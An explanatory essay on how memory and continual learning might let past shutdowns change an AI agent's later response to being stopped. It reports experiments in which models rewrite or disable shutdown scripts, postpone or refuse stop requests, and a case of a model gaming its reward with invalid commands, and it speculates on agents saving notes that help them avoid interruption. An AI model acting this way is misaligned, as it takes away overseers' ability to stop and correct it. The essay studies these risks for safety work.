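# How past shutdowns could shape an AI system's later behaviour through memory and continual learning

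## What a shutdown can leave behind in an AI system

A shutdown event is any outside interruption of a running AI system. Operators cause such events all the time. They pause an agent to check its work, kill a process that is using too much memory, put an older version back after a bad release, or withdraw a model for good. People who work on AI safety want this to stay easy, and they worry about shutdown resistance, which means that a system continues, delays, refuses or tampers when someone tells it to stop. (The term describes behaviour and implies no motive.)

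Some AI systems now keep notes from one job to the next, and some developers update a model from its own use, so an interruption may leave a lasting trace. A stored trace of this kind is a shutdown record if a later run can read it or a later update can train on it. If the record changes how the system responds to a later shutdown event, the change is carry-over. Carry-over could make a system stop more readily, or less readily, than one without a history of interruptions. Most discussion of the problem considers each shutdown separately, so it doesn't address this effect.

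### Weights, context and sessions

Most of the systems in question run on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces a continuation. Its output depends on its weights and the contents of its context window. The weights are the billions of numbers that training has set, and a saved copy of them is a checkpoint. The context window holds the text available to the model at a given moment, such as its instructions, the conversation so far and the files it has opened. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) write this dependence as π_θ(· | c), where π is the model's policy (the probabilities of its possible outputs), θ is the weights and c is the context. If the architecture is fixed, experience can affect later behaviour only by changing the context or the weights.

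An agent is a model inside a program that carries out the actions the model outputs and feeds the results back. A session is one run of an agent, with its own context window. Most models in use today are frozen, meaning their weights do not change while people use them. If an agent with a frozen model and no notes is shut down and restarted, the second session has the same weights and a new context. Information about the shutdown can reach that session only if the shutdown left a mark in the files or databases the agent works on.

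Different kinds of shutdown preserve different things. A pause halts the process but keeps its state, so the same session can resume later with its context intact. A stop ends the session, and the context is lost unless something has saved a copy. In a rollback, an operator can return the model to an older checkpoint, the agent's notes to an earlier copy, or its working files to a backup, and restoring any one of these leaves the other two unchanged. AI Engineer's *Continual Learning*, a guide for people who build such systems, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025. An update had made the model agree with users excessively, so OpenAI first changed the prompt and then restored the previous model. Retirement takes a model version out of service altogether. Its successor has different weights but may well inherit the old notes.

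### The end of a training episode

There are two different kinds of ending for a frozen model, and anyone who argues that it must learn to avoid shutdowns, because models learn from reward and a shutdown cuts reward off, is confusing the two.

In reinforcement learning, a training program lets the model attempt a task, scores the attempt with a number called the reward, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. One attempt is an episode. Episodes end constantly, and the training program needs a rule for what each ending implies. Many methods keep an estimate V(s) of the future reward to expect from a state s, and after each step they move that estimate towards a target:

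target = r + γV(s′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1. If the episode terminates because the task has succeeded or failed, no more reward can follow, and the target is r alone. If a time limit cuts off an episode that could have continued, the ending is a truncation, and the target still includes an estimate of the reward that would have followed. *rl-triton* (2026), which describes software for computing such updates quickly, applies this rule by using a successor value of zero after termination and a supplied continuation value after truncation.

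Whether the end of an episode counts as termination or truncation affects what the agent learns. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard interface for training environments, gives the example of a race. If crossing the line on the last lap counts as termination, the agent may finish on a course that would lead to a crash a moment later, because the episode ends before the crash. If it counts as truncation, the agent has an incentive to drive as though the race continued. This loses some reward before the line but makes driving near it safer. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) found a related effect in a small grid world with two goals, where an agent that treated the time limit as a real ending failed to learn the policy that would be best without a limit.

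While a system is learning, an ending matters because the update rule gives it a value and an update follows. When an operator shuts down a deployed model whose weights are frozen, nothing computes a target or adjusts the weights, so the checkpoint on disk doesn't change.

Training may have given the model some disposition towards shutdown before its release, and that disposition will show in use. But if the model is frozen and keeps no record of earlier shutdowns, its disposition is the same at the tenth shutdown as at the first, so the earlier ones haven't changed it. A shutdown can affect later behaviour if the developer trains on the transcript of the interrupted session. The session then becomes something like a training episode, and its effect depends partly on how the developer's software scores a session that breaks off in the middle.

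### Five steps from a shutdown to changed behaviour

Carry-over needs a chain of events, and a break at any point prevents it:

1. The shutdown event happens.
2. Something records it.
3. The record survives.
4. A later session reads the record, or a weight update trains on it.
5. The system responds differently to a later shutdown event because of it.

Suppose a company is using a coding agent to move its customer records from an old database table to a new one in forty batches. During batch 21, the company's website becomes very slow, and the engineer on duty stops the agent. This shutdown ends the session, and its context window is lost.

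An agent's memory may hold no record that it was shut down. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documents a feature that lets Claude, the company's model, keep files for later sessions. When a developer switches the feature on, Anthropic's software automatically adds a warning to the model's instructions: "ASSUME INTERRUPTION: Your context window might be reset at any moment". An agent that follows this warning will have saved a line such as "batches 1 to 20 done, 21 in progress" before the engineer stopped it. That line can't mention the stop, which came later and left the session no chance to add anything, so something else would have to record it. The surrounding program might log that a user ended the process, or the engineer might leave a comment. The next session might also find a half-copied batch, infer an interruption and make a note of it. But according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers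 your project*, the manual for memory in the coding agent Claude Code, the agent saves notes only when they seem useful for a future conversation, and some sessions leave none.

The record then has to last. Claude Code's automatic notes stay on one machine, so a later session on another computer or in the cloud will not have them. The memory tool's files sit in storage that the developer controls, and Anthropic recommends periodically deleting those that have not been opened for a long time.

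A surviving record may never be read. When a session begins, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever limit comes first. More detailed notes are in separate files, which the model opens only when it needs them. A remark about the engineer's intervention, in a file on database problems, could easily go unread through many later sessions. To influence the model through its weights instead, the transcript of the interrupted session would have to pass any filters the developer applies and end up in a batch of training data.

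If the next session does read everything and resumes at batch 21, the record has changed its behaviour, since without the notes it might have started again from batch 1. This is not yet carry-over, because resuming the work doesn't show how the agent treats an instruction to stop. Its response when the engineer interrupts again, perhaps at batch 33, would show that. The agent might halt at once, having switched to smaller batches so that a stop does no damage. It might ask for five minutes to finish the batch, or ignore the instruction until the batch is done. Or it might do exactly what it would have done without the record. Telling these cases apart requires running the same model in the same situation, once with the record and once without.

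A trace in an AI system's weights or notes may not change its behaviour. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained language models of three sizes on invented facts, using a single small weight update. Prediction error, the usual measure, fell for both the facts and the answers to questions about them, but recall stayed at zero when the models had to generate the answers themselves. More training would presumably have a larger effect, but the result shows that a trace in the weights doesn't prove that behaviour has changed. Written notes don't guarantee a change either. Anthropic describes its memory files as context that Claude tries to follow, and tells users who need to be certain an action is blocked to enforce the block in software outside the model.

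### Three channels

Continual learning, in the broad sense, is any lasting change from experience after release, whether in stored text or in weights. A record of a shutdown could be saved in a memory store, which is text or other data that a program keeps outside the weights and adds to the context of later sessions. The record could also affect the weights themselves, either through test-time training, in which the model adjusts some of its own weights while it processes an input, or through a deployment-time weight update, in which a developer computes new weights for a released model from that model's own use.

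| | Memory store | Test-time training | Deployment-time weight update |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What does it store?** | Notes, logs or past conversations | A compressed trace of the text the model is reading, in some of the weights | The combined effect of many scored interactions, in the weights |
| **Who writes it?** | The agent, its user or the surrounding program | An automatic rule, usually one that reduces prediction error | The developer's training software, using data from users |
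| **How long does it last?** | Until someone deletes or overwrites it | Usually until the input ends and the weights reset | Into later versions trained from the updated one, though further training may weaken it |
| **Can a person read it?** | Yes, if it is plain text | Not directly | Not in the weights; the training examples are readable if the developer keeps them |
| **Does restoring an old model version remove it?** | No | A reset has usually removed it already; if not, restoring the old weights does | From the weights in service, yes; from the stored training data, no |

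The memory store is the easiest of these to inspect, and it can have large effects without any change to the weights. Mirtaheri and colleagues tested a small open model on 109 tasks in four environments, including a code repository and a database. Without memory, it succeeded 28.8 per cent of the time on average. When the researchers put its own earlier attempts into the context, success rose to 49.4 per cent. Adding weight updates by reinforcement learning raised it only slightly further, to 51.6 per cent. The experiment measured skill at tasks and did not involve shutdown, but it shows that a model can learn from a record while its weights stay frozen. The drawback is that old and new experience must fit in the same context window, and the model has to process it all again each time.

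*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a different method, in which the model reads about a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words), slightly adjusts certain layers to predict that text better, and reads on. If the migration log contains a line about the engineer's stop, the weights shift slightly towards predicting similar text. The method uses no reward, so nothing marks the stop as good or bad. The model also retains exact details poorly. When a long identifier was hidden in 128,000 tokens of text, the model retrieved it 3 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for a standard model that can look back at every token.

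The trace usually doesn't last, either. *Universal Test-Time Training* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the common arrangement, in which the adjustable weights return to their starting values between sequences of text and the other weights stay fixed. If a shutdown ends the sequence, any changes to the adjustable weights are lost. Some newer systems keep the adjusted weights, or a small add-on to them, for the whole deployment. For carry-over, these systems belong with deployment-time weight updates, because later sessions inherit the change.

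The clearest public account of that last channel comes from Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor serves a version of its Composer model to users, turns their reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests the result and releases it, as often as every five hours. Leaving some sessions out of a repeated cycle like this, called a learning loop, can change what the model learns. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model had issued an invalid command, and the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts never earned a negative reward. Whether something comparable could happen with interrupted sessions depends on how a developer handles them.

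Rolling back a model shows most clearly that these channels are separate. Suppose the company blames the model for the slow website and returns to last month's version. The table is still half-filled, and the older model can still read the agent's notes on disk. If the model's developer runs a learning loop, the transcript may also still be in its training data. AI Engineer makes the general point that restoring earlier weights doesn't remove examples stored for future training, or undo messages already sent and database changes already made. Even if an example is deleted, weights already trained on it may still reflect it.

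### What "without any retraining" means

People often ask whether past shutdowns can shape later behaviour "without any retraining", but that phrase means something different for each channel. A memory store fully meets the condition because no weights change. Test-time training does change weights, so strictly speaking the model trains, but it does so automatically as it reads, without the developer launching a training run. A learning loop is a small training run that the developer has automated and repeats on a schedule. It counts as "without retraining" only in the loose sense that nobody has to order a separate run in response to a particular shutdown.

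So a shutdown may well affect later behaviour through one channel but not another. A note about the migration could affect the very next session. Test-time training that resets between sessions would carry nothing over from the interrupted one, unless the next session's input included a record of the stop. A learning loop could spread the effect of many interrupted sessions to every user of the model, including people whose own agents have never been stopped.

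## The view that shutdown history does not matter

The sceptical view is that past shutdowns add little to an agent's resistance to shutdown, even when it could keep a record of them, because whatever makes it resist is there before anyone stops it. The argument for this view is a reconstruction that combines two facts about software with claims researchers have made for other purposes, and some of those researchers might well reject the conclusion.

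Stopping an AI system does not update its frozen weights, and a killed process often saves no record of the shutdown. An opponent of this view can accept both facts, because another program or a person can still record it.

The next premise is that models have already learned about shutdown from their training text, which presumably includes many stories and papers about people switching AI systems off. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on varying amounts of text about AI to test how it affects later behaviour. Extra documents about badly behaved AI made the models behave worse, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. The study concerned misbehaviour in general, so the further step, that one more log entry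 about a shutdown adds nothing to what a model has learned, comes from the reconstruction of this view rather than from the study.

An agent might also work out from its current task that a shutdown would get in the way. In their argument from instrumental convergence, Nick Bostrom and others say that staying in operation helps with so many goals that agents with very different goals will tend to seek it. The argument doesn't require the agent to have any experience of shutdown. A commenter on Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that the risk would be about the same even if an AI system had to rediscover the value of staying on every time it started afresh. This is close to the sceptical view, though the commenter was discussing where the danger comes from, not the effect of memory.

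Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the convergence argument needs more premises. An agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and staying on could serve one goal while damaging another. This is a good objection to the claim that agents will resist shutdown, but a much weaker objection to the claim that an agent that does resist needs no history of shutdowns to do so.

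### Resistance without a record

The main evidence for this view comes from experiments in which models resist shutdown although their context contains no record of an earlier one. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Each model had a list of simple maths problems and a command that fetched the next one. Partway through, the model received a message warning that using the command again would run a script to shut the machine down. The researchers counted a trial as resistance if the model still managed to answer later problems, for instance by rewriting or disabling the script.

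Three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials, according to Thorstad's summary. Others rarely or never resisted. The news site Ukranews reported that eight of the thirteen models prevented the shutdown at least once in 1,000 attempts when the prompt didn't mention allowing it, and that six still did when the prompt told them to allow it.

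The wording of that instruction had a large effect. According to the figures Thorstad reports, asking the model to comply in the user's message reduced resistance to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent when the instruction made clear that it should comply even at the expense of its task. The rate fell to 2 per cent only when the wording gave the instruction priority over "literally any other instruction".

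Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions and which developers generally intend to carry more weight. Even with an explicit instruction not to interfere, some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97 per cent of trials. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* likewise reported that Grok 4's rate rose from 93 to 97 per cent after the researchers, who work at Palisade Research, made their wording stricter. That looks at odds with the 2 per cent above, though placement may explain the difference. In any case, a single percentage for how often Grok 4 resists shutdown would mean very little.

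In an earlier round of the experiments, the researchers also told models that the machine held their only copy and that after a shutdown "you will never run again". Every model they tried this on resisted substantially more often. The researchers warned that the line was unrealistic and that the models may have treated it as fiction. Still, telling the models about their future raised resistance without telling them anything about the past.

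Thorstad urges caution about all the results because the experiment used one kind of task, no model could have done serious harm, and most of the stubborn resistance came from Grok 4. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) is broader. They cut off a recording of an agent at work, insert a request to stop, and ask a model for the next move. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a cryptographic signature that shows whether the request came from the trusted operator.

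The tests used six requests: a plain "stop now", an emergency halt from a human overseer, a production incident, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task, and a warning that the agent had nearly used up its token budget. Each of seven models received each request at ten points in each of 150 recordings, for a total of 63,000 tests. Postponing, refusing and carrying on with the task all counted as non-compliance. The overall non-compliance rate was 0.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs to fix, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat, a set of real developers' sessions with a coding agent.

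Individual models varied widely around those averages. On Terminal-Bench 2, Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply 11.7 per cent of the time, while Fable 5 always complied. The behaviour also appears in settings that are less obviously tests. Two other models, acting as judges, scored the benchmark transcripts at 0.95 and above on a scale where 1 means certainly a test. They gave the SWE-chat transcripts 0.79, about the same score as they gave a separate collection of transcripts from real use.

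No condition in ShutdownMod, including those in its appendices, varied what a model remembered of earlier shutdowns. Each trial contained one request. The software blocked any task commands the model produced, and answering "terminate" didn't cause a lasting shutdown. In the SWE-chat tests, the recorded work could be another model's. ShutdownMod is therefore good evidence that non-compliance can occur without a shutdown record, but it doesn't show how much a record would add.

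Biyani and colleagues ran a smaller set of tests without signature checking, with 300 planned responses per model on each benchmark, and non-compliance rates were often much higher. The published figures for the two sets aren't strictly comparable, because a reply that neither stopped nor did any task work, such as an empty or malformed one, counted as non-compliant only in the runs without checking. To make the sets comparable, the last two columns below count every reply other than a registered stop as non-compliant.

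| Terminal-Bench 2, per cent of replies | Non-compliance as published, with checking | Anything but a stop, with checking | Anything but a stop, without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7 | 26.1 | 47.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5 | 28.5 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9 | 5.9 | 29.1 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0 | 6.1 | 23.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.7 |

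Six of the seven models still stop less reliably without the check. DeepSeek stops much more reliably without it, perhaps because it often made mistakes in the more complicated reply format that checking required. The runs with checking also left out some badly formatted replies, so even this comparison is rough. Fable 5 had the same amount of history in both sets of runs, yet its failures to stop rose from 6 to 23 per cent without the check.

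### Explanations in the present situation

If history isn't causing the resistance, something else must be. Researchers have proposed several causes, and more than one may be at work.

One possible explanation for non-compliance is that models carry on because they have work left to do. Google DeepMind built a close copy of the maths experiment and moved the shutdown request to after the model had submitted its answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro then complied in all 1,000 trials, and o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500. The ShutdownMod results partly fit this explanation. With signature checking, non-compliance was lowest on all three datasets when the request cancelled the task. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek's non-compliance rate rose from 1.6 per cent near the start of a recording to 6.1 per cent near the end, and claims to be nearly finished became more common in later positions. But on Terminal-Bench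 2, the overall rate peaked around the middle and then fell.

Ambiguous instructions are a closely related cause, since a model told both to finish its task and to stop may have no instruction about which takes priority. Google DeepMind's researchers tested this, counting anything other than immediately running the command that triggered the shutdown as a failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 7 per cent of the time with no advance instruction about shutdown and 84 per cent when the prompt told it to allow one. When the prompt also said that shutdown took precedence and explained how to comply, it passed 100 per cent of the time, even when the researchers told it that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. The clarified prompts also worked on o3 and o4-mini.

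Gemini's written reasoning may partly explain these failures. The possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle appeared in a third of the failures without an advance instruction, and in 89 per cent of the rarer failures with one.

Google DeepMind's team concluded that the original experiment gives little evidence of a drive for self-preservation. They didn't claim to have ruled one out or that their wording would work everywhere, and Palisade's clarified prompts had worked less well. The commenter quoted earlier suggests instead that a model does recognise that avoiding shutdown would help, but gives more weight to an explicit instruction. Full compliance under a clear instruction is consistent with both explanations.

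A model may also doubt that a shutdown request is genuine. On Terminal-Bench 2, 38.6 per cent of the non-compliant replies in the main runs of ShutdownMod described the request as suspicious. Most of these replies came from Qwen, and few came after the model had used the signature check. Such doubts are sometimes right. Biyani and colleagues hid fake stop requests in files and query results that agents read during their tasks. The correct response was to ignore them. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 fakes, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none. So some of the reluctance that looks bad when an operator tries to stop an agent also helps it resist fake requests from attackers.

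Doubt can't be the whole explanation, because some models confirmed the signature and still didn't stop. On SWE-chat, 60.8 per cent of non-compliant replies came after a successful check. Some of the non-compliance looks more like confusion about the controls than defiance. In 18.5 per cent of the non-compliant SWE-chat replies with a usable reason label, the model accepted the request in words and asked for no delay, but then chose the "postpone" option.

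A separate model assigned the stated reasons for the main runs by reading the replies. The explanation a model gives for its behaviour may not be the cause.

| Stated reason, per cent of labelled non-compliant replies | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request seems suspicious | 7.8 | 38.6 | 20.7 |
| The task comes first | 12.0 | 22.0 | 25.8 |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
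| Accepts the request but chooses "postpone" | 1.8 | 0.0 | 18.5 |
| Reads the request as a deadline | 4.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| No reason given | 52.1 | 23.9 | 9.1 |
| Other | 7.8 | 9.3 | 17.1 |

The "deadline" replies misread an instruction to stop as a deadline for finishing the work. When told that its token budget was nearly gone and that it must stop, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". None of the categories used to label the replies concerns earlier shutdowns, but the researchers didn't ask the labelling model to look for mentions of them.

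The remaining explanation is a habit learned in training. Palisade's researchers think the most likely cause is that reinforcement learning teaches some models to put finishing tasks ahead of following instructions carefully, although Live Science reported that they said this needed more work to confirm. Such a habit would explain why a model that has never seen a shutdown message treats it like any other obstacle and works around it. This explanation fits the sceptical view less well than the others do, because it places the cause in the system's past. Training runs also include interrupted episodes, and how the training software scores them could affect the habit.

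Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) show how indirect such influences can be in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They searched for small training sets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in ways a reader wouldn't expect. They found 6,575 across eight target behaviours, including resisting shutdown. A typical set had about 150 prompts and responses. Because they searched for these sets deliberately, the count doesn't show how often ordinary data has this effect. They also judged the models' written answers to questions, not what the models did when someone stopped them. Still, the results are further evidence that a tendency to resist shutdown needn't come from a record of being stopped.

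### Why "not necessary" does not mean "no effect"

The experiments show that a system can resist shutdown without a record of an earlier one. This does not prove the sceptical view that such a record makes no difference. Smoking causes lung cancer, even though some people who have never smoked get it. Similarly, a task, an unclear prompt and a habit from training might be enough to produce resistance, and a record of past shutdowns might still make it more or less likely.

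The sceptic's best evidence gives some reason to expect shutdown history to have an effect. Changing the wording of one instruction cut Grok 4's rate of resistance from 72 to 2 per cent, and adding a sentence about never running again raised resistance in every model Palisade tried it on. A memory store adds text to the context, so a record of a shutdown is the same kind of input as the text varied in those experiments. A note that the last stop was a mistake and that the job must be finished this time could plausibly have a large effect, though a bare entry such as "session ended by user" may have none.

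The premise about training text has a similar weakness. A model may know that people shut AI systems down without knowing that this particular engineer stops the migration agent whenever the website slows. A record can supply that. And Tice and colleagues found that changing the amount of text about AI changed behaviour, so general familiarity with the subject doesn't make further text irrelevant. (They added it in pretraining, on a far larger scale than a note in a file.)

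A simple model of choice shows exactly where the argument has a gap. Thorstad describes the model, which is by Elliott Thornley, who also worked on ShutdownMod. An agent can leave a shutdown button alone, in which case someone presses it with probability g, or interfere and lower that probability to f. Suppose the agent prefers the outcome it expects if nobody presses the button, and is indifferent to interference as such. Under Thornley's assumptions, it will interfere. The sizes of f and g don't matter as long as f is smaller, so a record of shutdowns that only raised the agent's estimate of g would not change its choice. This agent is close to what the sceptic has in mind.

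Now add a cost c for interfering, such as lost time or the breach of an instruction. If U is the value the agent expects with the button unpressed and P the value with it pressed, interfering is worthwhile only when

(g − f)(U − P) > c

Let U − P be 10, f be 0 and c be 1. An agent that puts the chance of a shutdown at 5 per cent would gain 0.5 by interfering, which is less than c, so it leaves the button alone. If its notes list several recent stops and it raises its estimate to 20 per cent, the gain is 2 and it interferes. But the notes might also show that work resumed after each stop with almost nothing lost. If that reduces U − P to 4, the gain is 0.8 and the agent leaves the button alone again. Language models may not weigh their options this way. The example shows only that an agent can have a reason to resist its first shutdown, and that its history can still make it more or less inclined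 to resist.

### What the sceptic would have to show

The sceptical view is true almost by definition for a frozen model with no memory store. For an agent with a memory, the view is that past shutdowns have little or no effect on later behaviour, and only experiments that vary what the agent remembers can test this. With small changes, ShutdownMod could be used to compare a run that includes a note about earlier shutdowns with a run that includes an equally long note about something else. The second note is needed because any extra text might change the result.

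Such a test would have to be large. In the runs without signature checking, Grok 4.6 failed to comply 7.3 per cent of the time on Terminal-Bench 2, and with about 300 responses the 95 per cent interval ran from 4.7 to 10.0. If a record of past shutdowns added two percentage points, the increase could easily go unnoticed in a sample of that size. Even zero failures in 1,000 independent trials is compatible with a true rate of about 0.3 per cent. The test would also be most informative in a setting where the model sometimes stops and sometimes doesn't. A model that already resists 97 per cent of the time has almost no room to get worse, and a very forceful instruction could hold resistance near zero whatever the notes contain.

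The test would also have to vary the kind of record. Even if a bare log entry made no difference, an explanation of why the operator stepped in, or a description of what the agent was doing just before, might. The test would also have to cover more than the moment of the request. Biyani and colleagues point out that their method can't detect an agent that keeps its operator from asking it to stop. A record might be most useful to an agent for this purpose, since it could show what prompted the last intervention.

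Such evidence would still cover only frozen models. If a developer trains a model on interrupted sessions, the sceptic would need to compare it with one trained on the same data minus those sessions. The datasets that Ye and colleagues found are a reason not to assume that the sessions make no difference just because their transcripts look harmless.

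## The view that written memory is enough

On the view that written memory is enough, past shutdowns can shape an agent's later behaviour through its memory store alone, even if the model's weights never change.

Letta's *Continual Learning in Token Space* (2025) makes the general case for learning through text. Letta sells memory software for agents, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Like Mirtaheri and colleagues, it describes an agent by its weights θ and its context C. With the weights fixed, learning means finding contexts C₁ to C_N that keep the total loss low over a series of tasks T₁ to T_N:

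Σ ℓ((Cᵢ, θ), Tᵢ)

Here ℓ measures how badly the agent did on a task. If ℓ counts every unfinished task as a bad result, including those an operator ended early, notes that help the agent avoid interruptions will look like improvements.

### Lessons from failure

Agents that write themselves lessons date back to *Reflexion*, by Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023). Their method has three roles, each of which a language model can fill. An actor attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a third model reads the attempt, the score and any earlier lessons, then writes a short lesson explaining what went wrong. The actor has that lesson in its context when it tries again. The weights never change, and the memory usually holds only the last one to three lessons.

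One of the tests used AlfWorld, a set of household tasks in text form. AlfWorld reports only whether a task is complete, so the researchers needed a rule for deciding when an attempt had gone wrong. They decided it had if the agent repeated an action and got the same response more than three times, or took more than thirty actions. When either happened, the program had the agent write a lesson, then reset the environment and started another trial. Over twelve trials, the agent completed 130 of the 134 tasks. A version that restarted without writing anything stopped improving after six or seven trials.

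The thirty-action rule interrupts the agent from outside, and Reflexion treats the interruption as a failure that needs explaining. That is reasonable for an agent in a virtual kitchen. But if a developer's program handled an operator's stop the same way, the agent would write a lesson about how to avoid being stopped, which nobody would have intended.

The lesson may also be wrong. In one example from Shinn and colleagues, an agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It found both on the first desk, picked up the mug, walked to a second desk that had no lamp, and tried to use one there. In its written reflection, the agent blamed the order of its search and said it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. On the next attempt it picked up the mug first again, and succeeded because it stayed at the first desk. The reflection had also recorded where the lamp was, which seems to have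 been the useful part. So a note that misstates the cause of a failure can still change what the agent does.

On questions that require reasoning over several documents, Shinn and colleagues found that adding a written reflection improved an agent's accuracy by 8 percentage points more than only showing it its previous attempt. The benefit depended on good feedback. On 50 hard programming problems, reflection combined with tests of the agent's code raised accuracy from 60 to 68 per cent. Reflection without the tests lowered it to 52 per cent, apparently because the agent kept making harmful edits. A weaker model did not benefit from reflecting.

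Those results come from models several generations old, but developers still use the method. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes an agent that writes a lesson whenever it scores zero and keeps at most three lessons. When an operator stops an agent, the agent gets poor feedback, as it does when a test is missing. It can tell that its work ended, but often not why, so it has to guess.

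### From a session to a note and back

Anthropic documents its memory features in enough detail to follow a note through the whole cycle.

When Claude uses the memory tool, it automatically receives an instruction to record its status, progress and thoughts as it works. Claude Code is more selective and, according to Anthropic, saves four kinds of note: facts about the user, feedback, the state of a project, and pointers to outside information. Feedback covers corrections from the user and approaches the user has confirmed. If the engineer in the migration example stops the agent and types "don't run this during office hours", Claude may well save that correction, but if she kills the process without comment, there is no correction to save.

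For software projects that run over many sessions, Anthropic recommends a progress log. The AI system creates the log in the first session, reads it at the start of each later one, and updates it before each session ends. A session that is stopped early misses that last update, so the log is most likely to be out of date after a shutdown.

A memory store that only grew would soon fill the context window. Claude Code checks the length of its index file after each write and reminds Claude to merge or drop stale entries when the file nears its limit. Anthropic's *Dreams*, still a research preview, describes a more thorough process. A separate job reads an existing store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions, then writes a new store that merges duplicates, replaces contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds insights from the transcripts. A model can therefore also record a lesson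 from a stopped session afterwards, if a developer includes that session's transcript in the job.

The entries that survive the merging are unlikely to be a random sample. Anthropic advises users of Claude Tag, in which the people in a channel share one memory, that memory works best when it holds stable facts rather than a running log of events. One of Anthropic's sample instructions for a dream is to ignore one-off debugging notes. This is good advice for saving space, but it makes a dated entry about a single stop likely to disappear, while a general lesson drawn from the stop stays.

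With the memory tool, Claude automatically receives an instruction to view its memory directory before doing anything else. Suppose the migration agent starts a new session. It asks for a list of files, sees one named "migration_progress", and asks to open it. The developer's program returns the text, and Claude continues from there. The file name Claude chooses in one session can therefore determine what it knows in a later one.

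The file's text enters the prompt as the result of a tool call, as a search result would. Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for agents, works similarly. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains that the store appears to the agent as a folder. The system prompt contains a short description of the folder and any instructions the developer has attached, and the agent has to open the notes to read them. A note about stops would therefore usually lack the formal standing of a developer's instruction. It could still have a strong effect, since an instruction's formal standing was a poor guide to whether models obeyed it in Palisade's shutdown tests. Anthropic warns that if an attacker gets malicious text into a store, later sessions will read it as trusted memory.

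### How new beliefs can change an agent's aims

Seth Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that written notes can change what an agent effectively tries to do, as well as what it knows. He expects developers to add memory because it is profitable, since an agent without it is handicapped in the same way as a worker who can't form new memories. The agent will then accumulate beliefs about the world, which it uses to work out what its goals require. If those beliefs change enough, the agent will pursue different things in practice, even though nobody has altered its weights or its instructions.

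Herd compares this to a child who learns that meat comes from killing animals and becomes a vegetarian. The child perhaps cared about animals all along, and the new fact changed what that concern required. His example for AI is an agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people, which concludes that "people" includes some animals or some AI systems, and saves the conclusion. The agent's values are the same, but they now apply to a different group. That conclusion might affect an agent's attitude to switching off an AI system, although Herd wasn't writing about shutdown records.

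Herd granted that most of what an agent learns will just help it pursue the goals it has. His evidence for the more worrying kind of change was thin, mainly reports that chatbots with memory had claimed to be self-aware and that chatbots talking to one another at length had drifted into radical statements. He called these signals noisy and hadn't tried to reproduce them. He also thought that agents in April 2025 weren't competent enough to manage their own memories, and he knew of none that had the kind of memory he had in mind. That reservation is now out of date, because agents such as Claude Code choose what to save and rewrite it later.

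*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* develops the argument in a way more relevant to shutdown. An agent with memory can keep the conclusions it reaches when it reasons about its goals. A conflict between goals might prompt such reasoning, and the agent could resolve it by ranking one goal above the other. The models in Google DeepMind's shutdown tests faced a conflict of this kind. Without memory, an agent has to work out the ranking again in each session. A saved ranking, whether good or bad, could settle the conflict in every session where the agent reads the note.

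### One stop, three records

Return to the migration. The agent has resumed work and posted a progress report: 24 of the 40 batches are done. The engineer reads the report, realises that the job is running at the busiest time of day, and stops it. Three different notes could come out of this:

- "Stopped by operator at 14:10, migration 60% done."
- "Finish the migration before reporting status."
- "On a stop, save state and exit."

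The surrounding program might automatically record the stop but not the reason for it. The model in the next session would then know that operators do stop this job, and could guess why in several ways. It might conclude that the engineer objects to something and ask before going on. It might conclude that stops are routine and do little harm, since 60 per cent of the work survived. Or it might expect another stop and hurry.

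The bare fact also creates a problem, even if every session stops as soon as it is told to. An agent that checks its memory for unfinished work will tend to resume it. If the engineer meant to cancel the migration for good, a new session could still restart it from batch 25, and later sessions could restart it again after every stop. To end the job, the company would have to change the note as well as stop the session.

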